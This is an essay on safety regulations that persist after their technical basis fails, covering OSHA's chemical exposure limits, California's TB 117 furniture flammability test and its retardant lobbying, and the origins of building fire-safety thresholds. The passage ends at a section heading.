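The Supreme Court made limits harder to revise in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. OSHA had lowered its benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm, reasoning that benzene causes leukaemia and that no level was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. The leading opinion held that OSHA first had to show a significant risk at 10 ppm, a limit it had adopted in 1971 without having to show that it was safe.

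The justices did not precisely define a significant risk. They wrote that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour. They considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly insignificant. OSHA has since treated one extra death per 1,000 workers, over a 45-year working life, as clearly significant. After doing the extra analysis for benzene, it set the limit at 1 ppm in 1987.

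### Revising hundreds of limits at once

By 1987, ACGIH's limits were lower than OSHA's for 234 substances, and ACGIH listed another 168 that OSHA did not regulate. OSHA had completed only 13 rules under the ordinary procedure in 19 years, according to *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard* (Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport, 1991).

OSHA calculated that reviewing the chemicals already in use would take decades at this rate, so it tried to cover 428 substances in a single rule. In January 1989 it lowered 212 limits, set 164 new ones, raised one and left 51 unchanged. It had surveyed 5,700 firms and discussed more than 2,000 studies, and it estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

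Industry groups sued, arguing that OSHA had put too many substances into one rule to justify each limit properly. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also sued, arguing that the new limits were too weak and that employers did not need four years to install permanent controls. In July 1992 the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit vacated the whole rule, although the challengers had contested only 23 of the limits individually.

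The opinion in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*, reproduced on Justia, allowed OSHA to combine many substances in one rule but required separate evidence for every limit. For most substances, OSHA had summarised a few studies and declared the risk significant without estimating how many workers would fall ill. Its limit for bismuth telluride seemed to depend on a single study, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times the permitted concentration. OSHA had cited no studies for aluminium welding fumes.

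OSHA had also used safety factors, which allow for small studies and unusually sensitive people. If a study finds harm at 50 ppm, for example, a factor of ten gives a limit of 5 ppm. Toxicologists routinely use such factors, but OSHA had applied different ones to different substances without explaining how it chose them, so the judges could not tell whether a particular limit was reasonable.

OSHA also had to show that each limit was feasible in each industry it affected. This meant showing that a typical firm could meet the limit in most of its operations and that the cost would not threaten the industry's survival. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, OSHA had compared the dry cleaners' costs with the income of the whole personal services sector, which includes barbers, shoe repairers and funeral homes. The dry cleaners claimed that the real burden was more than ten times OSHA's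 estimate. OSHA had not examined the cost to the solvent's other main users, companies that degrease industrial parts.

### Was the court right?

The decision is hard to fault as a reading of the law. Congress had allowed a shortcut for two years, and that period was long over. The judges accepted that a single rule might have been the only practical way to update the limits, but said OSHA needed permission from Congress to issue one. Their demand for reasons also protected workers, since an unexplained limit can be too weak as easily as too strict.

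OSHA's source was also less reliable than it seemed. About 90% of the final limits were identical to ACGIH's. Robinson and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Castleman and Ziem, which found that 104 of ACGIH's limits relied on unpublished claims, often from scientists whose employers had a financial interest in the substance. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research institute that advises OSHA, thought 98 of the new limits were too weak. These problems are also a good argument against letting OSHA's limits follow ACGIH's list automatically, which would keep the numbers current but in effect let a private committee write the law.

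The remedy is much harder to defend, because when the court vacated the new limits, it restored the 1971 limits, which OSHA had never had to support with evidence of risk or feasibility. Most of those older limits would have failed the same test. Substances that OSHA first regulated in 1989 mostly went back to having no specific limit.

The AFL-CIO was on the winning side but lost a great deal, because its lawsuit helped make case-by-case standard setting the only method available. Nine months earlier, in October 1991, its secretary-treasurer, Thomas Donahue, had told a Senate committee that this method was "frustrating and painfully slow" (Multinational Monitor, 1992).

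### Carbon tetrachloride

Carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that OSHA regulated as a carcinogen in 1989, shows the effect clearly. Robinson and colleagues list several limits in milligrams per cubic metre, and the table shows these converted to ppm.

| Limit | Carbon tetrachloride (ppm) |
|---|---|
| OSHA, adopted in 1971 and restored in 1993 | 10 on average, 25 as a ceiling, brief peaks up to 200 |
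| ACGIH, 1987–88 | about 5 on average |
| OSHA, 1989 (vacated) | about 2 on average |
| NIOSH recommendation at that time | about 2 as a ceiling |

OSHA estimated that even its 1989 limit would leave 3.7 extra deaths per 1,000 workers exposed over their working lives, well above its own benchmark. The court criticised OSHA for leaving so much risk without showing that a lower limit was infeasible, then vacated the limit, which restored the earlier limit of 10 ppm, five times as high. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, the restored limit would leave about 18 extra deaths per 1,000. This figure is rough because few people work at exactly the legal limit for 45 years, and the risk may not be proportional. But it suggests that workers were better off under OSHA's poorly explained limit than under the one that replaced it.

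### Few revisions in half a century

By its own count, OSHA has set new limits for 16 substances under the full procedure since 1970. It has also issued rules for 13 carcinogens without setting a numerical limit. About 470 substances have an OSHA limit of some kind, while thousands of chemicals are in commercial use.

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), from Congress's audit office, found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to set a safety or health standard between 1981 and 2010. Individual standards took from 15 months to 19 years. Experts and officials blamed additional procedures, changing priorities and strict review by the courts. EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, a report on a Senate hearing, adds that OSHA took 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency to set a standard.

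OSHA tried again on a smaller scale in 1995. It identified 60 priority substances, reduced them to 20, and chose seven for detailed study. After several years it gave up without proposing a rule. It dropped several of the substances because exposure had fallen and companies had introduced controls voluntarily, and others because it decided that the remaining analysis of feasibility and cost would take too many resources.

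Even a successful revision can leave workers facing a large risk. Morrison's *Reaching the limit on PELs* traces OSHA's 1971 limit for hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer, to a recommendation some 30 years older. OSHA replaced the limit in 2006, after petitions, lawsuits and a court order. The new limit, 5 micrograms per cubic metre, was five times the level NIOSH had recommended in the late 1970s. OSHA estimated that 45 years of exposure at the new limit would cause more than 10 lung cancers per 1,000 workers.

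Legal procedure may not be the whole explanation. In 2007 a witness told a House committee that the obstacles "don't fully explain the near complete halt", in testimony published by the House Education and the Workforce Committee Democrats. The witness blamed delays in White House review and political leaders who did not want to act. Adam Finkel, a former director of OSHA's health standards programme, told Morrison that industry and unions both supported new limits in general but would not give anything up to get them. These accounts are plausible, since a court order eventually produced the chromium rule. But an administration that wants to act must still prove its case separately for each substance, and a few years in office are often not enough to finish even one rule.

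### Would weaker rules have protected more people?

John Mendeloff, a policy researcher, argued in *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988) that OSHA regulated too few substances because it regulated each one too strictly. Strict limits are expensive to meet, so companies fight them, and OSHA then spends years collecting evidence that will survive in court. Meanwhile, it does nothing about hundreds of other substances. Mendeloff thought OSHA could prevent more illness with moderate limits on many more chemicals.

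Suppose a strict rule prevents 90 illnesses a year and takes eight years to write, while a moderate rule prevents 60 and takes two. After eight years, OSHA could have one strict rule that prevents 90 illnesses a year or four moderate rules that together prevent 240. Unions might reasonably object that workers exposed to the first chemical would be worse off under a moderate rule, and that OSHA might never return to strengthen it.

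The 1989 rule was close to what Mendeloff wanted, and its failure shows a problem with his argument. Many companies and unions supported the rule, but it took only a few opponents to bring it to court, and the court required the same kinds of findings for a modest limit as for a strict one. The law also requires OSHA to protect workers as far as feasible, which makes it hard for the agency to settle openly for less. Moderate limits might reduce opposition, but they probably wouldn't save much time unless Congress changed the law.

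### Telling employers that the legal limit is too weak

OSHA went back to enforcing the old limits on 23 March 1993. In the June notice that formally restored them, it called many out of date and not protective enough. An enforcement memo, Clark's *Compliance and Enforcement Activities Affected by the PELs Decision* (1993), included a model letter for employers whose workers were exposed to more than the 1989 limit but less than the legal one. In the letter, OSHA called the legal limit "insufficiently protective" and recommended that the employer follow NIOSH or ACGIH instead.

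Inspectors could also use the general duty clause, which requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. But they had to show that the employer knew of the danger at that level of exposure, which is much harder than comparing a measurement with a legal limit. Some states kept better limits. Of the 25 states and territories with their own programmes, 12 said in 1993 that they would keep enforcing the 1989 limits, and California still has an extensive list of its own.

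Many large companies voluntarily use stricter limits, but OSHA's legal limits are still the most widely used. ISHN's *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date* reports a safety magazine's survey of its subscribers, in which 85% of safety staff used OSHA's limits, 35% used ACGIH's and 24% used their own company's.

In 2011 even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, wrote that it supported updating OSHA's chemical limits. In October 2014 OSHA asked the public for ideas on how to regulate chemicals faster within the law. It suggested estimating the risks of similar chemicals together and concentrating its feasibility studies on the industries with the highest exposures. The request has not led to a general revision. As of June 2026, OSHA still described many of its limits on its website as "outdated and inadequate for ensuring protection of worker health" and said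 they remained in effect.

### The three dates

No single study refuted the whole list. NIOSH recommended stricter limits for some substances in the 1970s, but the clearest date for the failure of the list's technical basis as a whole is 1987, by which time ACGIH itself had set lower limits than OSHA's for 234 substances.

OSHA acknowledged the failure in January 1989, when it ruled that hundreds of its existing limits left workers at significant risk.

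OSHA replaced those limits in the same rule, but the court's decision restored them in March 1993. Most are still in force more than 30 years later, so the last date is blank.

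## California's furniture flammability test: a requirement with a paying constituency

The courts stopped OSHA from changing its limits, but California's furniture regulator faced no such barrier, and in 2013 it replaced its flammability test by ordinary rulemaking. By then the test was 38 years old, and experiments had suggested for decades that it did little to make furniture safer. Chemical manufacturers profited from the test and campaigned to keep it.

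### Twelve seconds of flame on bare foam

Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), which California introduced in 1975, required the polyurethane foam inside sofas and chairs to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. Laboratories tested the foam without its cover. The bulletin also included a smouldering test for the filling and a minimal requirement for the fabric, according to *The Feasibility, Benefits and Costs of Adopting TB 117-2013* (2016), a staff report from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products.

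TB 117 let manufacturers choose how to pass the test, and most added flame retardants, chemicals that make a material harder to ignite or slow its burning. Blum and Babrauskas's *Flame Retardants in Furniture* lists three common ones: pentaBDE, TDCPP and Firemaster 550.

TB 117 applied only in California, but the fire engineer David Rich writes that manufacturers made nearly all American furniture to meet it (*Fire Safety Science News, No 36*, 2014, a newsletter of the International Association for Fire Safety Science). California is a large part of the market, and a company making two versions of every sofa would have had to stock them separately and keep the wrong ones out of Californian shops. Buyers in the other 49 states therefore got the retardants too, although their legislators had never voted on them, so retardant makers could protect a national market by winning arguments in one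 state capital.

### The fabric burns first

Like the furnace test for walls and floors, TB 117 tested one component at a time. In a real sofa, a candle or match flame usually reaches the fabric before the foam. Once the fabric is burning, the foam is exposed to a flame many times larger than the test flame.

Ohlemiller and Shields (2008), in *Assessment of a Medium-Scale, Polyurethane Foam Flammability Test*, explain that retardants containing bromine or chlorine work mainly in the gas above the foam. They slow the reactions there so that the hot gas rises away before it can burn properly, and the flame goes out. But burning fabric supplies a row of small, steady flames that keep the gas alight. A foam that goes out by itself can therefore still burn well inside a cushion, unless it contains a lot of retardant.

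The two NIST researchers built chairs from six commercial foams with very different amounts of retardant, covered them in polypropylene fabric and held a gas burner against them for a minute. When they repeated the test on three of the foams with a layer of polyester fibre under the fabric, which is common in modern furniture, all three produced a serious fire, even the heavily treated ones. The tests show how little the retardants help once the materials around the foam are burning. They do not show how often a candle would set a chair alight, because the burner was much stronger than a candle.

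### Treated and untreated foam compared

*Flame Retardants in Furniture Foam* (Babrauskas, Blum and colleagues, 2011) concluded that nobody had shown a measurable safety benefit from TB 117. Vytenis Babrauskas had run some of the earliest experiments at the National Bureau of Standards. In 1983 he burned comparable furniture with ordinary foam and with TB 117 foam, and found no measurable difference in peak heat release rate, the most heat a fire gives off per second. The peak matters because the smoke in a room becomes deadly at about the same time. Blum and Babrauskas add that fires in treated and untreated furniture took equally long to peak, so the treated foam gave people no extra time to escape.

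A 1988 study from the same bureau seemed to contradict this. It found that people had more than 15 times as long to escape a room in which every product contained retardants as one in which none did. According to Rich, the retardant industry misquoted this result to suggest that TB 117 furniture alone would provide that much extra time. The furniture in the study had foam of twice the usual density, with bromine and chlorine retardants as well as 35% alumina trihydrate, a mineral retardant. Ordinary TB 117 foam contained about 5% of a single retardant. The study is good evidence that very large doses work, but no sofas on the market contained that much.

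Other researchers studied whether furniture caught fire in the first place. In 1995 the Upholstered Furniture Action Council, the furniture industry's fire safety body, considered adding TB 117 foam to its voluntary programme. It ran tests and found no significant, consistent difference in ignition or flame spread. In 1997 CPSC staff reported that the test on bare foam "did not predict full scale ignitability". Treated foam ignited and kept burning when a small flame set fire to its cover. CPSC tested treated foams again in 2012 and found no practically significant gain in safety.

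Matthew Blais and Karen Carpenter of Southwest Research Institute in Texas got a more favourable result in 2013. *Flame Retardants help slow down the spread of fire*, a summary by BSEF, a trade body for makers of bromine retardants, reports that flames spread 25% more slowly through treated foam and that retardants helped to prevent ignition by small flames. According to the summary, the sponsors were a retardant makers' association and the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main lobby.

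The sponsorship doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the details of the tests weaken the case for TB 117. Under an ordinary cotton cover, the sofa with treated foam caught fire from the same small flame as the untreated one. It burned less intensely and lasted 36 minutes instead of 15, but the treated foam contained 8% retardant and was about a third denser than the untreated foam, and Blais and Carpenter burned only one sofa of each kind. The retardant made the biggest difference on bare foam, which is what TB 117 tested, although almost nobody sits on foam without a cover. When they removed a fire-resistant cover and applied the flame directly to the foam, untreated foam caught fire from a 295-watt flame, while treated foam needed a burner of about 19,000 watts.

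The two sides therefore disagree partly because they tested different things. Critics mostly tested ordinary doses of retardant under ordinary fabric, and looked at ignition and peak heat. Supporters relied on tests with heavier doses, denser foam or exposed foam, and put more weight on how long a fire took to grow.

Some of the favourable evidence had public funding. Southwest Research Institute also burned furniture for the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, and Blais concluded from the data that TB 117 foam delayed the worst of a fire. Critics replied that the samples he compared had different densities and that the fires started in different places. Marcelo Hirschler, a fire safety consultant, argues in the IAFSS newsletter that TB 117 foam resists a match and delays a large fire by more than a minute, which can be long enough to save a life. But even Hirschler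 thought the old test was "not a good enough solution", because it could not stop a burning sofa from setting the whole room alight.

Fire statistics have not settled whether TB 117 worked. Hirschler writes that fire losses fell faster in California than in the rest of the country, probably in part because of TB 117. Blum and Babrauskas write that fire death rates in California fell no faster than in states without a furniture rule. Both could be true, since losses include property. A statewide trend is weak evidence about one rule, because smoking, smoke alarms and housing were changing too. A narrower 2001 study for the Upholstered Furniture Action Council examined deaths from furniture fires started by small flames, the kind of fire TB 117 was meant to prevent, and found no measurable effect from the rule.

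### The chemicals in the dust

Flame retardants escape from the foam into the air and stick to household dust, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toxic flame retardants common in household couches* (2012). PentaBDE builds up in living things, and researchers have found traces of it and related chemicals in breast milk. They have linked these chemicals to neurological disorders and to liver and thyroid damage. Californians had more pentaBDE in their dust and bodies than people in other states.

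Manufacturers stopped making pentaBDE at the end of 2004, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but furniture makers still had to pass the test, and many switched to Firemaster 550. There was less evidence against this replacement. Scientific American reported that the EPA did not consider it a health risk, although studies were continuing. Hirschler objects to treating all flame retardants as poisons, since there are hundreds and he counts only three that manufacturers withdrew after research associated them with possible health problems. He is right that each chemical needs its own evidence, but collecting it takes years, and by then manufacturers may have moved on to another chemical.

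The health evidence made TB 117, a test with little or no benefit, much harder to justify. It did not affect the test's technical basis, because a test can prevent fires and still cause harm in other ways.

### A surgeon's story

In April 2011 a California Senate committee heard testimony on a bill that could have reduced the use of flame retardants in furniture, according to *Finalist*, a Pulitzer Prizes page about the *Chicago Tribune*'s reporting. David Heimbach, a burn surgeon and former president of the American Burn Association, described a seven-week-old girl who had died after a candle set fire to a pillow without flame retardants. The bill failed, as earlier ones had.

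Patricia Callahan, a *Tribune* reporter, was at the hearing. According to Nieman Reports, she found it bizarre that the baby's mother had supposedly put the candle in the crib. Her colleague Sam Roe searched 16 years of county medical examiner records and found nobody who had died as Heimbach described. The Association of Health Care Journalists adds that Heimbach had told of different babies on other occasions, all killed by candle fires. The candle was important because the flame in TB 117 was about the size of a candle's.

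Heimbach's sponsor was the Citizens for Fire Safety Institute, which described itself as a coalition of ordinary people. Callahan and Roe (2012) reported in *Fear fans flames for chemical makers* that retardant manufacturers used front groups and questionable testimony to defend the rules that created demand for their products. Heimbach denied being "in the pocket of industry". In *Copious Chemicals in Your Couch*, the environmental group NRDC quotes him explaining that the story was anecdotal and that he "wasn't under oath".

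The series appeared in May 2012, and California dropped the open-flame test the next year. Most of the technical evidence was old by then, although the 2011 review had collected it and the health research was growing. As with Dual_EC_DRBG, the requirement ended soon after journalists exposed its backers' motives.

### Concentrated benefits and sincere defenders

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose flame retardants add $5 to the price of each of the ten million sofas sold in a year. Each buyer loses $5, too little to justify a trip to Sacramento, while a handful of companies share $50 million in sales and can easily afford lobbyists. Political scientists call this pattern concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. It explains why the industry could keep sending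 witnesses to hearings that most of the people who paid for the chemicals, and breathed them, did not attend.

But Olson's theory fits less well than it first seems. Furniture makers bought the treated foam, so they bore the cost before their customers did. They were also already organised, and their council had paid for two of the studies that found no benefit. They may have tolerated the rule because their competitors had to follow it too, so they could all pass the cost on to customers.

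The theory also does not easily explain why some firefighters and officials defended TB 117 without earning anything from retardants. Many of them sincerely believed in it and had plausible reasons. In 2014, John Hall of the National Fire Protection Association attributed 31% of deaths in furniture fires to some kind of flame, mostly flames from another burning object. TB 117 was the only rule in North America that addressed such fires. The test was also convincing to watch, because treated foam did resist the flame. Not all firefighters agreed, however, and some spoke about the health risks of retardants.

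In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, offered a better explanation for this mixture. He observed that both Baptists and bootleggers benefited from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists supplied the moral argument, and the bootleggers made money while legal shops were closed. Retardant makers similarly needed allies whose concern for safety was genuine, because legislators would probably have listened more to a firefighter or a burn surgeon than to a chemical company.

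In 2002 California drafted a better test, TB 117 Plus, which applied a small flame to the fabric, padding and foam together. Manufacturers could have passed it by putting a fire-resistant layer under the fabric instead of using retardants. If safety had been the only motive of TB 117's defenders, we might expect them to have pushed hard for a better test like this one. The state never adopted it, and Hirschler blames unnamed "outside influences". Without knowing who they were, we can't say that the retardant industry blocked the draft. Commercial interest best explains the organised campaign of the later years, but it may not explain why TB 117 survived its first two decades.

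### From a flame to a cigarette

The new test, TB 117-2013, uses a lit cigarette instead of an open flame. The California Bureau of Household Goods and Services' *Technical Bulletin 117-2013* (2019) describes a plywood model of a small seat, padded with standard foam and covered with the fabric under test. The operator lays the cigarette in the crease between the seat and the back and covers it with sheeting. The fabric fails if it is still smouldering after 45 minutes, if it chars more than 45 millimetres up the back, or if it bursts into flames. Manufacturers can use a fabric that fails if they put a barrier layer that passes its own test underneath it.

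Smouldering fires were a more sensible target than open flames. CPSC staff estimated that fires starting in upholstered furniture killed about 390 people a year between 2011 and 2013. Of these deaths, 170 were in fires started by cigarettes and other smoking materials, which a smouldering test could address, and 20 were in fires started by small open flames that a test could address. The Bureau also wanted to reduce or eliminate the industry's reliance on retardants, which manufacturers no longer needed because their foam no longer had to resist a flame.

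In 2016 the Commission asked its staff whether TB 117-2013 should become a national standard, and they advised against it. They knew of no study showing that the small model predicted how full-size furniture covered in smoulder-prone fabric would smoulder. The standard foam varied from batch to batch and the standard cotton velvet from roll to roll, so a material could pass one day and fail another. Staff had also seen smouldering travel down into the crease, where a measurement of charring up the back would miss it. They concluded that the test would have an "unknown impact on safety". They criticised the Commission's own 2008 proposal, which also relied on a small model, just as strongly, and recommended abandoning both.

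Congress adopted the California test anyway. In 2019 the House passed a bill to extend it nationwide, and the test became federal law in December 2020, taking effect the following June. Most manufacturers already met the test, so a national version cost them little and protected them from differing state rules. That argument probably persuaded Congress more than any evidence about smouldering did.

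In the same month, NIST published *Full-Scale Experiments to Demonstrate Flammability Risk of Residential Upholstered Furniture* (Zammarano, Hoehler and colleagues, 2020). The researchers furnished three rooms as living rooms, each with a sofa that met TB 117-2013, and set fire to a cushion on the sofa's arm. The two rooms with ordinary sofas reached flashover, when almost everything in a room ignites at once, after about six minutes. In the third room, where the sofa had a barrier fabric with no added flame retardants, flashover took 21 minutes. Each type of sofa was burned only once, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

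### Did one weak requirement replace another?

Regulators twice relied on a small, convenient test without showing that it predicted what happens to a whole sofa. The Bureau acknowledges in the bulletin that the results do not necessarily indicate how a material will perform in full-size furniture.

The cigarette test is probably still better than TB 117. Researchers repeatedly found little or no benefit when they compared TB 117 foam with ordinary foam, whereas the effect of the cigarette test is mostly unknown. It may well prevent some fires, since a fabric that smoulders badly on the test model is a poor choice for a sofa. It also targets a much larger cause of death. And it gives manufacturers less reason to use flame retardants, so it would probably do less harm even if neither test prevented any fires.

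Hirschler predicted that it would do more, because manufacturers would choose synthetic fabrics that resist cigarettes but burn fiercely. The NIST experiments provide a little evidence against this. A sofa covered in polyester burned much like one covered in a cotton blend, although Hirschler was more worried about polypropylene. His broader objection, that a cigarette test does nothing to slow a fire once the furniture is in flames, is harder to answer. Smouldering furniture often bursts into flames, and according to Zammarano and colleagues about two-thirds of deaths in furniture fires happen when the fire has spread beyond the room where it started.

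Bringing back the small flame would not help much either, since even perfect resistance to small flames would prevent an estimated tenth of the deaths at most. A limit on how fast a whole sofa burns would address far more of them. But burning every combination of fabric, padding and frame would cost too much, so NIST is developing a smaller test, which it has yet to show predicts full-size fires. The federal law names the 2013 edition of California's test, so an improved California test would not automatically replace it.

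### The three dates

CPSC staff showed in 1997 that TB 117's test on bare foam did not predict whether finished furniture would catch fire. Babrauskas had already found in 1983 that treated foam did not reduce a fire's peak heat.

California's furniture bureau acknowledged the problem when it removed the open-flame test in 2013, although it justified the change partly by the need to reduce flame retardant use.

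The requirement ended on 1 January 2014, when TB 117-2013 took effect.

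## How to detect a requirement that has outlived its basis

Researchers spent three decades burning furniture to find out whether California's flammability test worked. Few requirements get that much attention. An official or engineer who suspects that one is outdated may have only the text and a few weeks to look into it. It helps to work through seven checks in order:

1. Find out who set the requirement, when, and why.
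2. List the assumptions it depends on.
3. Compare each assumption with present conditions.
4. Compare outcomes in places that do not have the requirement.
5. Find out whether the body responsible for it still defends it.
6. Separate the technical defences from the others.
7. Ask whether a committee would adopt it today if it did not already exist.

A rule's history can show that the original reasons for it no longer hold, but the rule may still work for reasons its writers never considered. Comparing outcomes with and without the rule tests it directly, but if the danger is rare, there may be too few cases to learn from. Looking at who defends a rule, and how, usually helps explain why it has survived more than whether it is sound.

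### Where 18 metres came from

Many British fire safety rules change at a height of 18 metres. English guidance recommends 90 minutes of fire resistance above that height, instead of 60. The Building Safety Act 2022 puts blocks of flats under a special regulator if they have at least seven storeys or are at least 18 metres tall.

Eighteen metres is about 60 feet, a figure Law and Bisby traced back through old London laws. In 1855 James Braidwood, the head of London's fire service, persuaded Parliament to adopt a size limit of 216,000 cubic feet, the volume of a cube with 60-foot sides. This was supposedly the largest space in which firefighters could safely tackle a fire. The limit predates the Tooley Street fire of 1861, in which Braidwood died, although many people trace it to that fire. In 1894 London began to require extra means of escape above 60 feet, apparently because firefighters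 could not rescue people from higher up.

Even then, the 60-foot figure was too high for rescues. The brigade's wheeled ladder was 55 feet long and reached only 50 feet up a wall, so London lowered that threshold to 50 feet in 1905. But 60 feet remained in use elsewhere, appearing as 18 metres in a 1971 code of practice. In 2000, England replaced its 20-metre threshold for 90 minutes of fire resistance with 18 metres.

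The 1894 rule was based on the assumptions that firefighters would rescue people from outside, that their ladders reached about 60 feet, and that people on the upper floors might have no other safe way down. These are now mostly out of date. According to IAFF's *Single-Stair Buildings Increase Risk* (2026), a set of talking points from the North American firefighters' union, a 107-foot ladder reaches about 103 feet in ideal conditions, although trees, wires and parking often get in the way. New English flats above 11 metres should also have sprinklers.

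So nobody seems to have chosen 18 metres by comparing the risks at different heights. It is still reasonable to have stricter rules above some height, because a taller building takes longer to get down from and more people have to do it. The history only shows that there was no particular reason to choose 18 metres over 15 or 25.

The 30-metre threshold, above which English guidance recommends 120 minutes of fire resistance, comes from a 100-foot limit that London set in the 1930s to keep enough daylight in the streets. The committee behind that limit thought the argument about danger from fire would "not bear the tests of analysis". The limit still became a fire threshold, because London let its council ask for extra fire precautions in anything taller.

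Tracing a requirement's origin takes a lot of work, and it can fail if nobody kept records, as with the temperatures on the furnace curve. Law and Bisby had to read Victorian statutes and evidence given to parliamentary committees, and one of their sources for the Scottish rules of 2001 was a telephone call. Legislators who set numerical thresholds now, including those in AI laws, could save their successors this work by publishing their reasons for choosing them.

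### Two stairways above three storeys

Most American states and cities base their building rules on the International Building Code, a model code written by the private International Code Council. Its 2024 edition requires two stairways in apartment buildings with more than three storeys. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a non-profit that lobbies to relax this rule, published a study of it in 2025 with the Center for Building in North America.

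Pew's researchers trace the rule requiring a second stairway to a fire in New York in 1860. It started in a basement bakery and climbed the building's only staircase, which was wooden. The firefighters' ladders could not reach past the fourth floor, and ten people died. New York then required a second way out of apartment buildings, but exempted those made of materials that do not burn. Today's model code has no such exemption, even for a concrete building with sprinklers. Denmark dropped its requirement for a second stairway when builders switched from wooden to concrete stairs.

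Pew estimates that the second stairway adds 6% to 13% to the construction cost of a small building. In one proposed building in New Jersey, it took up 7% of the floor area.

New York, Seattle and Honolulu allow one stairway in small apartment buildings of up to six storeys, so researchers can compare outcomes. Pew found 4,440 modern single-stairway buildings of four to six storeys in New York. Between November 2012 and March 2024, fires killed three people in these buildings and 465 in the rest of the city's housing, or about five a year per million residents in each group. In Seattle, Pew found one death, in a building that may count as having only three storeys. It could not estimate how many people live in such buildings there, so it could not calculate a death rate.

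Pew concluded that these buildings are "at least as safe as other types of housing", but three deaths are too few to support that conclusion.

### What three deaths can show

Suppose a city expects five fire deaths in a group of buildings, based on past rates, and five people die. That count is weak evidence that the buildings are as safe as expected, because small numbers vary a lot by chance. The 95% interval for the true long-run average runs from about 1.6 to 11.7 deaths. With an average of 1.6, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing five or more deaths, and with an average of 11.7, a 2.5% chance of seeing five or fewer. A doubled risk would mean an average of ten deaths, which is inside that interval, so the count doesn't rule it out.

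Pew's figures are even less certain. The rest of New York's housing had 465 deaths in 102.5 million occupant-years (one person living there for one year), or 4.54 per million. At that rate, single-stairway buildings would have had 2.8 deaths in their 617,801 occupant-years. They had three, with an interval of 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing that interval by 2.8 gives a risk between 0.2 and 3.1 times that of other housing.

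The calculation also treats each death as a separate event, although two of the three people died in the same fire. Counting fires instead avoids this but widens the range.

The comparison group also matters, because most of New York's other housing is old and much of it has no sprinklers. *Building for Safety* (Rodnyansky, 2025), a presentation by one of Pew's own researchers, puts the death rate at 1.2 per million residents in American apartments built since 2000 and 7.7 in older ones. The rate for newer apartments in New York State was 2.3.

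| Single-stairway buildings compared with | Expected | Observed | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other New York City housing, by deaths | 2.8 | 3 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Other New York City housing, by fatal fires | 2.1 | 2 | 0.1 to 3.5 |
| Newer apartments in New York State, by deaths | 1.4 | 3 | 0.4 to 6.2 |

The last row is only a rough guide. The state's rate covers a single year and must be based on very few deaths, since there were only 23 in newer apartments nationwide. Pew's group also seems to include buildings from as early as 1968, some of which may not have sprinklers. But a fairer comparison would probably make single-stairway buildings look worse than Pew's comparison does.

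How the three people died is better evidence for Pew's view. One was a woman in a first-floor apartment. The others were a couple on the top floor of an illegally subdivided building, where someone had been sleeping next to a space heater and a lit candle. Neither fire seems to have reached the stairs, so a second stairway would probably not have helped.

Even so, a record of no deaths caused by the single stairway doesn't prove much. By a common rule of thumb, if something has not happened in a given number of occupant-years, its true rate could still be as high as three divided by that number. Here that upper limit is 4.9 per million occupant-years, about the same as New York's death rate from all residential fires.

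More data would help but would take a long time to collect. To rule out a doubled risk, Pew would need nearly three times as many occupant-years, enough to expect eight deaths, and would have to observe about eight. To rule out a 20% increase, it would need data covering more than 100 deaths.

### Rescues and failed sprinklers

Death counts can also hide a danger when firefighters rescue people who might otherwise die. In the Netherlands, about one home in ten is in a low block of flats with a single stairway, according to Smith, Brody and Acorn's proposal to change the American code, *Single-exit R-2 occupancies, up to six stories*. Rodnyansky's figures show that these blocks had 11% of the country's fatal house fires, roughly in line with their share of homes, but 27% of the rescues. The Dutch government wanted residents to depend less on the fire service, so it commissioned a study, which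 found that self-closing apartment doors could cut the risk of needing rescue by up to 76%.

If there are too few fires to count, engineers can model what has to go wrong before a requirement makes a difference. *Minnesota Single-Exit Stairway Apartment Building Study* (Baldassarra, Ozog and colleagues, 2025) compared four designs, one with two stairways. It found that the number of stairways mattered only if the sprinklers failed to control the fire, someone left the burning apartment's door open, and the stairway door on that floor was open too. Smoke would then fill a single stairway before most people had decided to leave, while people on other floors of a two-stairway building could use the other stairs.

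In Minnesota's fire records, sprinklers worked about 88% of the time. The study estimates that if inspections raised this to 96%, an eight-level building with one stairway would be no riskier than the four-level, one-stairway buildings that Minnesota already allows. It might still be less safe than an eight-level building with two stairways.

The IAFF argues against single stairways by citing the same study's finding that sprinkler failure accounts for about 97% of the modelled risk. But Baldassarra and colleagues report that figure for every scenario they analysed, so it doesn't show that one stairway is riskier than two. The union also points out that apartment fire deaths fell by about 61% between 1980 and 2023. Most codes already required two stairways in 1980, so the fall is better evidence for sprinklers and smoke alarms, which became more common during that time.

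Its strongest objection to a single stairway is that firefighters and residents would have to share it. In a model by California's fire marshal, evacuation took 2 minutes 23 seconds, but 6 minutes 35 seconds when firefighters were coming up the only stairway. However, the modelled building had about 4,500 square feet per floor, and New York normally allows a single stairway only up to 2,000. Smith and colleagues reply that keeping residents and firefighters on separate stairways often fails in practice, because buildings of this size have no loudspeakers to tell residents which stairs to use.

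A fire in Manhattan on 4 May 2026 shows why the objection is serious. It killed three people and injured 14 after smoke filled the building's only stairway (Sequeira, 2026, *States weigh housing cost cuts against fire safety concerns*). The article does not give the building's age or mention sprinklers, so the fire may have little bearing on modern buildings. But if the building was in Pew's group, this fire alone would have doubled the group's deaths.

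### Who still defends the rule, and how

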